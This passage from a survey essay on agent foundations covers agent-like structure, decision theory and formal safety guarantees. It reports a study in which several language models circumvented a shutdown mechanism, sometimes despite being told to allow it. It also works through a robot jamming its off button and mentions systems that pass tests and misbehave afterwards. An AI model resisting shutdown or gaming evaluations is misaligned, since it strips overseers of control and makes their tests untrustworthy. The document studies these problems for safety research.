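If theorems about ideal behaviour don't tell us enough about trained systems, researchers could look inside the systems instead. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with parts that model the world, represent a goal and search for ways to reach it. Researchers now call this the agent-like structure problem. A proof that it must would let people infer a dangerous system's internal layout from its behaviour, even if it had an unfamiliar architecture.

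A giant lookup table that lists the right action for every situation could behave exactly like an agent without modelling or planning anything, so behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has agent-like parts. But a table covering every sequence of 100 yes-or-no observations would need about 10³⁰ entries, far more than any computer could store. Theorists therefore hope to prove that a system must have agent-like parts if it both does well in many environments and is reasonably small. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair expects that such a system would have to work out which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly, and lists proving this as an open problem.

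Richens and colleagues' 2025 world-model theorem and Cifuentes's 2026 extension are partial answers, because they cover the model of the world but not the goal or the search. A system could use its knowledge without having a distinct part for the goal or for the search.

Altair asks how to tell whether a trained system contains an optimiser, a question that is hard even to state precisely. Under his rough definition of optimisation, a bottle cap might qualify as an optimiser, because it confines the water to a small set of states, and so might a ball rolling downhill. Altair keeps both on a list of test cases, along with evolution and people. A useful definition would have to distinguish a bottle cap from a chess program, preferably without requiring anyone to know what the program is for.

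Experimenters have made progress on particular systems without a general definition. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to read the network's internal predictions of which way it would push each box, and found that it planned several moves ahead, though nobody had programmed it to plan. When they edited the plan inside the network, its moves changed to match. This is good evidence of agent-like structure, but the researchers had to guess in advance which concepts a Sokoban planner would use, and they would have to guess again for a system with a different job.

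Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals in a similar way. They trained probes to predict a language model's utilities from its internal activity, and in larger models the probes did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. This shows that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses that information to guide its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman's competition gives some reason to doubt that it does so outside surveys.

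### Telling an ideal agent from a bundle of habits

An alternative to the idealised agent is to model a trained system as having many learned habits and rankings, each active in some situations. Both models can fit the results of one kind of test, so researchers need to compare behaviour across different kinds. They could estimate a system's utilities from its choices, then use them to predict which tasks it abandons during long unsupervised work, what it does with spare time and money, and how hard it tries. The idealised agent would be a good model of that system if one set of utilities predicted all those behaviours, and editing the system's internal representation of the utilities changed all those behaviours together. The same result in a system that isn't a language model would make the case for architecture-independence much stronger.

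Lasting incoherence would count against the model only where it leaves the agent worse off. Researchers could train agents in a simulated market where other traders exploit every cycle in an agent's preferences. If Grace's argument is right, the cycles will disappear. If the agents became very capable but still lost money through these cycles, or kept preferential gaps without losing anything, theorists would need a different account of what capable agents have in common.

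Researchers could test the power-seeking theorems with little compute by training a small network on each of the 24 reward functions at the junction and counting how many turn right. They could then add a source of resources that was absent from training. An agent that pursues a goal should learn to use the resources when they help with it and leave them alone when they don't, whereas one that relies on habits would probably ignore them in both cases.

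## Decision theory: does a system's way of learning decide how it chooses?

Even an agent with a consistent utility function needs a rule for working out what each option is worth. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right when someone else can predict the agent's choice. Part of their disagreement is about which choice is rational, and no fact about how engineers build an AI can settle that. However, the choice a given system actually makes may depend on how developers trained it.

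### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected you to take both.

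Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If you take one box, you have a 99% chance of finding the million, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, on average. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. They take one box, and would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theorists consider only what your choice causes. Your choice can't change whether the million is already in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that it is, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

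Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere that procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has probably already run something like your procedure, so you should take one box. Evidential decision theorists agree about this case but not about some others, such as a version where both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. An evidential decision theorist then takes both boxes, since the million is certain. A functional decision theorist still leaves the $1,000, because the predictor supplies the million only to people whose procedure would leave the $1,000.

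Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. On a simple reading of evidential decision theory, you shouldn't smoke, since smoking is evidence that you have the gene. Causal and functional decision theorists who enjoy smoking would smoke, because their choice can't affect whether they have the gene and the gene doesn't run their decision procedure.

People who take one box usually leave richer. Those who take both reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes would gain $1,000 by taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that many decision theorists have strong opinions about the best theory for this problem without specifying how to measure performance. Taking one box is better if we measure the average winnings of people who follow a rule, while taking both is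 better if we measure how much an act gains given what is already in the boxes. We can't determine which measure to use by running experiments on AI systems.

### What a reinforcement learner does

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines how value-based learners, a common class of learning algorithms, would behave. These algorithms estimate the average reward from each action in each situation. They usually take the action with the highest estimate and occasionally try others.

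Bell and colleagues assume a predictor that knows the learner's policy, meaning the probability of each action, but not which action the learner will take this time. They think this suits AI, because someone with a program's source code may be able to predict its probabilities but not each random draw.

In their version, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. The chance that the opaque box is full equals the learner's probability of taking only that box. If that probability is 90%, the opaque box is full 90% of the time whichever action the learner takes, so taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 14. The learner therefore starts taking both more often, which makes the opaque box full less often. Both averages fall, but taking both still pays 5 more on average than taking one. The learner ends up always taking both and earning 5 a round, although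 it would earn 10 if it always took one.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it prescribes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one isn't, because an agent with that policy would earn 15 instead of 10 if it took both on a single occasion.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. They assume that the learner eventually chooses the highest-valued action almost every time, and that its value estimates become accurate once its policy settles. If the policy weren't ratifiable, accurate estimates would be higher for some other action, and the learner would switch to it.

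Some learners never settle on a policy in a problem called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you die if Death goes to the same city. Death knows your policy and chooses Damascus with the same probability as you do. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to toss a fair coin. But a learner that takes its highest-valued action except when exploring can't settle on a fair coin toss. If survival is worth 10 and the learner stays in Damascus 90% of the time, staying is worth 1 on average and fleeing is worth 9. The learner therefore comes to favour Aleppo, but then Death is more likely to go there too, and staying in Damascus becomes the better choice again.

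Learners that vary their choices more smoothly do settle in many such problems if they reduce their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which these learners almost surely never settle. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, and a learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away from it.

These results also matter outside philosophy. A self-driving car might do better on any one day by driving carefully. But if other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, so careful driving would work less well as a policy than it did in daily trials.

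Small changes to the problem or the learner can reverse the result. If the predictor guesses the learner's actual *action* with a fixed 99% accuracy, a value-based learner will take one box, because it will find that one box pays $990,000 on average and two pay $11,000. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple reinforcement learners reached the choice with the highest expected utility in its version of Newcomb's problem. A learner that stops exploring too early might also keep taking one box, because it never finds out what two would pay.

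Learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions usually settle on the best policy they consider, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements another approach, an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case among the possibilities it considers.

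How a system learns can therefore determine whether it takes one box or two. Network structure matters much less to the theorem, since either a lookup table or a neural network can store the estimates. The theorem would still apply if the transformer were replaced, but not if the system learned in some other way.

### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

In December 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, and several colleagues published a set of Newcomb-like questions, now called DTBench. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that language models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to take one box. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 407 questions that test whether a model can reason correctly about Newcomb-like problems and 130 that test which theory it favours.

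Newer models do well on the reasoning questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. This shows that a model can work out what a causal or evidential decision theorist would do, but it doesn't show what the model itself would do.

Informal tests suggest that most models favour one box. In June 2025, every model in *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* chose one box. In a later test, models from early 2026 also took one box, and they chose to smoke despite the gene. A functional decision theorist would make both choices, while a simple evidential theorist would refuse to smoke and a causal theorist would take two boxes.

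The models may have learned these answers from people. One commenter noticed that some of them called the predictor "Omega", a name common on the forum LessWrong but not among philosophers in general. Many LessWrong users favour taking one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* cautions that a model's stated reasons may differ from its actual ones, and that wording the question differently might change its answers.

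A later experiment changed a model's views by training it. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time and graded each by its average score against the other 15. They reinforced answers that beat the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though 16 cooperators would each score 1 and 16 defectors would each score 0.

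After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed the other way. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this training method, because it adjusts a model's probabilities directly instead of estimating the value of each action. But the training moved the model in the same direction, towards the action that does better when the other copies' behaviour is held fixed.

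The researchers chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and they don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Kimi's answers after training were also inconsistent. Asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. But it never answered yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. One commenter who usually prefers functional decision theory thought the theory should probably recommend defection in this game.

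The network and the training method were the same throughout, so an AI's architecture alone doesn't determine which theory it favours. The source of the reward can matter too. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that try to earn a high score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on an action's expected value, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own.

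### From a shutdown theorem to a reward function

Elliott Thornley, who challenged the coherence theorems, has taken decision theory closer to a training method than most researchers have. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved that this is hard for a large class of agents.

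Suppose a robot expects to collect 10 coins if it stays on and 2 if someone switches it off. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the off button, and the robot can reduce this to 10% by jamming the button. It expects 6 coins if it leaves the button alone and 9.2 if it jams it. If it expected more coins from being switched off than from staying on, it would press the button itself.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists the theorem's main assumptions: the agent's preferences are transitive, it plans by working backwards from later choices, and it cares about interfering with the button only because of the results. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

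Thornley's solution is to make preferences incomplete on purpose. In his terms, a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it should prefer two coins to one in a short trajectory, and five coins to three in a long one, but have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, starting from a model of an AI that assists a person.

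Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this idea into a reward function. They define preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. To train such an agent, they have it play the same game many times in a row without being able to tell one round from another. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

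λ^(N − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has played four rounds, three long and one short. In round five, (*i* − 1)/*k* is 2. Another long run multiplies the reward by 0.9¹, or 0.9, and a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The length that the agent has chosen less often therefore gets the larger multiplier. Since the agent can't tell which round it is in, it can't alternate deliberately. Thornley and colleagues prove that it does best by choosing each length equally often and collecting as much as possible in each run, given its length.

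This is rather like Death in Damascus, because whichever option the agent favours becomes less rewarding. Standard value-based methods can't learn to choose at random, so Thornley and colleagues used a method that directly adjusts the agent's probability of choosing each option. Incomplete preferences can be defined without mentioning a learning algorithm, but training an agent to have them depends on which algorithm is used.

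An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. But outside such games, nearly every action leaves some chance of both a short run and a long one. Thornley argues that an agent with these preferences that also meets some other plausible conditions will never give up anything to make one length more likely than another.

Suppose an agent is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, when the draft would score 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores would then be 3 and 8. This would raise its expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would do it. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because its draft would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late.

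### What the experiments found

In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins effectively. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated this with neural networks and tested the agents on new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same run length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the run length it had chosen.

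| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, Thornley's reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, Thornley's reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement learning methods. A neutrality of 0.75 means fairly uneven choices, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about that. The higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

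They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written questions about tasks with short and long runs. Before training, Qwen gave the longer run a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave it 78.9%. On 500 new questions after training, the probabilities were 48.7% for Qwen and 50.2% for Llama, and both models almost always chose the better result for each length.

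A harder test used 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech, in which the models could pay to delay shutdown. The models had seen nothing like this in training. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports that the share of questions on which paying was the model's most likely choice fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

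This is evidence that the training generalises, but a fully neutral agent would never give up score to influence when it is shut down. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying would improve its score for every length, which goes beyond neutrality. The models only chose between written options, and nobody has yet tried the training on an agent that could interfere with its own shutdown during a long task.

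### Whether neutrality is worth its cost

Thorstad objects that the definition of usefulness doesn't account for a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A fully neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet gets the highest possible usefulness score. An ordinary agent would learn to take the long run and collect 100.

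He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Even a causal decision theorist would reject that argument, because paying does reduce the chance of jail. The neutral agent similarly ignores its influence over how long it will run. But it has to ignore this influence to avoid resisting shutdown, so developers can't get the safety without accepting some of the drawback.

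Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in practice, when they rarely face a simple choice between a short run and a long one. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

Thorstad also doubts that the original theorem shows much about dangerous AI. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. He argues that a request to shut down could likewise change what an AI wants to do, either because it cares about people's wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley and colleagues reply that an AI that treats requests this way must already have roughly the right goals, while their proposal is meant as a failsafe for an AI that has learned the wrong ones.

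Experiments on existing models fit Thorstad's account better than the theorem's. He discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the models stopped resisting. An agent that simply preferred to stay on would not have complied just because someone explained how. However, none of these models had much to gain by staying on, and later models may behave differently.

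Training may also fail to make neutrality robust. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. No one has tested this comparison. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents can benefit from filling gaps in their preferences, so further training for performance might undo the neutrality.

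### Decision theory on the five tests

As a standard of rational choice, decision theory is mostly independent of architecture, because it applies to people and machines alike. Functional decision theory is a partial exception because an agent has to know whether a predictor or another AI runs the same procedure, and that may depend on how each of them works internally. Two copies of a program clearly do, but there is no agreed definition of "the same procedure" that covers a transformer and a very different system that usually gives the same answers.

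Whether a decision theory fits real systems matters less if the theory is a standard, since a standard isn't wrong just because real systems fall short of it. How closely a case must match a theory's assumptions varies. The evidential argument for taking one box works with predictors far less accurate than 99%, but it isn't clear how similar two systems must be before a functional decision theorist should treat them as running the same procedure. The theories have substantive content, since they rule out different choices. Kimi's training suggests that developers could connect a theory to a real system by training the system to follow it, though they would still have to choose the theory.

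Decision theory depends more on architecture when it is used to predict what a system will do. Bell and colleagues' theorem fails the scope test because it covers only value-based learners. It fits today's language models poorly, since developers mostly train them with other methods. It also describes only where learning can end, and a learner may take a long time to get there or may stop exploring first. But the theorem has definite content and a good bridge, since anyone can calculate the ratifiable policies for a simple problem, then train a learner and see whether it settles on one.

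Thornley's shutdown theorem passes the scope test, but researchers don't know how well its assumptions fit trained systems or how much an agent can depart from them before the conclusion fails. His reward function is an unusually practical way to apply the theory in training, and developers could try it on any new architecture that learns from reward and can choose at random. They would also have to check whether the system remembers earlier rounds. If it does, it can earn the full reward by alternating between long and short runs according to a plan, and it will never learn to be neutral about when it shuts down.

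## Formal guarantees: which parts carry over to a new system

Thornley's reward function changes how an AI learns. Researchers who work on formal guarantees try instead to prove that a system stays within set limits. The proof may be about the actions an AI proposes, the weights of one network, how a system learned, or every possible program. If engineers replaced the transformer, only some of these proofs would still apply.

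### Checking the output instead of the AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

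Suppose an AI sets the doses of an insulin pump. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in 100,000. The AI proposes a schedule of doses, and the verifier tries to prove that the schedule meets this limit for every pattern of meals the world model allows. The pump follows the schedule only if the verifier succeeds, and otherwise uses a simple backup program.

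The AI could be a transformer, a hand-written planner or something nobody has invented yet, because the verifier checks only the schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "agnostic" about how developers produced the AI. But their definition also allows proofs about the AI itself, covering everything it might do, and such proofs would usually have to account for its internals. The design is fully independent of architecture only when the verifier checks outputs rather than the AI itself.

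The other components can also depend on how an AI is built. A world model that experts write by hand stays the same whichever AI uses it. For complicated settings, though, developers would probably need machine learning to produce the world model, and its mistakes would then depend on how the system that produced it learns. Specifications can also depend on the AI's internals. A rule against harmful advice is about outcomes, so checking it requires a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but they would then need a method for reading its beliefs, and that method might have to differ for each architecture.

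The verifier is the easiest component to trust. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. People could therefore let an untrusted AI search for the proof and rely only on the verifier.

If the verifier does not use the AI's internals, safety depends on the world model and the specification. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

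A more capable AI can make ε larger. It searches harder for actions that score well, and some of those may score well only because of errors in the world model or the specification. A new system might therefore need a better world model, even though no component of the design refers to the system.

### Whether anyone can write the world model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), doubts that people can write good enough world models. He argues that chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a verifier would rarely have accurate enough data about starting conditions. He is puzzled that advocates dismiss limits that engineers have understood for decades.

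Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete theory of everything people ordinarily encounter. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists are rewriting theirs in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Another commenter answered that nobody could use fundamental physics alone to predict how water freezes under pressure. Scientists choose different approximations for each problem, and they need experiments to decide which to use. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

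Omohundro also pointed out that developers can design new systems to make proofs feasible, instead of having to verify existing software. Chip designers do this to some extent, but they usually prove only small parts correct and test the whole chip by simulation.

A commenter who likes verified software explained where formal verification stops working. A programmer can prove that some code will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But if the program uses the internet, a series of harmless-looking requests could trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the world model would have to include the code of every server the program could reach. Software is also the easy case, because a computer can simulate it exactly. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, thought that some proposed proofs about biology would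 take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro has the narrower goal of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. This protection would also let people firmly limit how much computing power an AI can use. Another commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere else.

None of these objections depends on the AI's architecture, so they don't show that the guarantee would fail if engineers changed the AI. They do show that the guarantee is strongest where people can describe the whole relevant environment, as they can for a microprocessor. It is weakest where an AI deals with people, living things or the open internet, the cases alignment researchers worry about most.

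### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified gatekeeper. In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis dated May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

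ARIA also moved £18 million from machine-learning research to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, said he would probably have chosen none of the teams that applied for the machine-learning money. He now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities those teams would have developed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, he has since become a technical adviser.

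The programme's first target is cybersecurity. In a funding call that ran until July 2026, ARIA asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can now verify. A good precedent is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. However, the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI can do most of it.

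Proofs about finished software hold no matter which AI wrote it, but verifying software is a more modest goal than guaranteeing what a general AI will do. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. She also writes that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and aligned it is, and that the programme monitors whether alignment methods generalise across paradigm changes. A new kind of AI could make it harder to trust the specifications it helped write for new proofs.

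### Proofs about one network

Researchers can also try to prove something about a network's weights. Many networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with zero:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*).

Suppose *w*₁ is 2, *w*₂ is −1 and *b* is −0.5. Two sensors report inputs of 0.6 and 0.4, each accurate to within 0.1. At those readings the total is 0.3. Errors in the readings can change it by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1), which is also 0.3, so *y* must lie between 0 and 0.6. If the specification allows outputs up to 1, this calculation proves that the unit meets it for every pair of inputs in the range.

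The proof uses this unit's weights. If further training raised *w*₁ to 4, the output would lie between 1 and 2, and the proof would fail. An architecture without weighted sums would need a different kind of calculation.

Such bounds also become looser from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer subtracts the outputs of two identical copies of this unit. The difference is always zero, but if we know only that each output lies between 0 and 0.6, we can conclude only that the difference lies between −0.6 and 0.6. An exact method can consider each combination of on and off units separately, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

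A proof can be much shorter if researchers understand how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, running a network on all 16.8 million possible lists would prove its accuracy. Gross and colleagues instead worked out how the networks do the task. Roughly, the networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it. The researchers turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights.

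Researchers tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test any explanation of this kind for accuracy and simplicity.

The main obstacle is that even a good explanation leaves out many small, patternless parts of the weights, and a proof has to cover the worst case, where the errors they cause all add up in the same direction. If there are 100 such effects of up to 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total error of 1. If the effects were random and independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.1.

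The transformers had only one layer and lacked some standard components. Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to another kind of small network, trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could reuse the general procedure on this second design, but first they had to find a new explanation. Nobody has come close to such a proof for a large language model.

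In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a way to avoid proofs about networks. His group's software examines a network that has learned to add, writes Python code that does the same thing, and proves the code correct for all numbers. The code can then replace the network. But the software still has to be able to extract code from the network, and few tasks can be specified as clearly as addition.

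### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate what a network will typically do, rather than prove what it will do in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by an ARC researcher, describes the goal as estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically, even if no test has shown it doing so. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure.

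ARC's main conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, states that for networks with random weights, of any architecture, and for any desired precision, some calculation from the weights estimates the average output at least as well, on average, as running the network on random inputs. For example, if the total input to a single ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running it. ARC has a method that passes summaries such as the mean and standard deviation from layer to layer. It beats random sampling on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of layers of units such as ReLUs.

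These calculations never assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. In the post's example, each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score over the first 2³⁰ numbers. If 1,000 checked scores add up to 40, a pollster would divide by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. ARC's method assumes that the unchecked scores cancel out, so it divides by 2³⁰ and gets about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody has proved that the scores are independent in this way, but ARC thinks that when such an assumption fails, someone can find the structure that explains why. This caution is valuable if a model might behave well only while people are testing it.

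The conjecture covers every architecture, but ARC has to build each estimator for a particular one. Trained networks are also harder to estimate than random ones because training gives them structure. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that the finished code reveals only what the program does. A network's weights could obscure its workings in the same way, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. That would require access to the training process, and perhaps new techniques for each learning algorithm.

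According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also done little work on real-world inputs or on defining the behaviour an AI should have.

### What learning theory can promise

Learning theorists can ask how much testing would justify trust in a system, without analysing its weights. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes the Aligned-PAC framework, which extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

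Developers in this framework write many separate requirements, each with a way to measure errors, a range of situations and a maximum acceptable error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. A car that fails the emergency requirement can't make up for it by imitating people even better on ordinary roads.

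A system may meet the requirements its developers trained it on but fail others from the same population. To measure this gap, a tester draws

*N* = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements and tries the system in 1/ε situations for each. The tester then makes the same number of checks on the training requirements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured gap is within ε of the true one, when each failure counts as the square of the excess error. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the tester needs 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 situations in all.

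The proof applies regardless of how the system works or how it learned, as long as the system stays fixed during testing. But the tester must be able to draw requirements at random from a population that represents what people want. The test situations must also resemble those the system will face in use, because a system that recognised tests could pass all 70,120 of them and misbehave afterwards.

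High precision also requires a lot of data. With an ε of 0.001, the same method needs about 35 million new requirements and 70 billion situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a more efficient method, but it would still need millions of situations. Their guarantee is therefore better suited to common failures than to rare disasters. They also propose a way to train systems to meet the requirements, but it needs further assumptions about the models it combines.

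Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, assumes much more about the learner. An ordinary Bayesian learner does best if one of its hypotheses describes the whole environment correctly, but the real world is too complicated for that. An infra-Bayesian learner can use hypotheses that leave some probabilities unspecified, and it chooses the action with the best worst case. For example, if it knows only that a machine produces a red ball between 30% and 60% of the time, a bet that pays $10 for red is worth at least $3 on average, and a bet that pays $10 for any other colour is worth at least $4, so the learner takes the second bet.

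Theorists can prove limits on how much such a learner loses through ignorance, even if its hypotheses leave out most of the world. The proofs don't refer to network structure, but they cover only systems that learn and choose in this way, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces such a system. UK AISI wants researchers to find a language for hypotheses in which the time needed for ideal planning grows only moderately with a hypothesis's length. Without such a language, the theory may describe agents that no computer could run.

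### Limits on every gatekeeper

The clearest architecture-independent results are about what no system can do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. The theorem applies whether the programs are written by a person or by any kind of AI.

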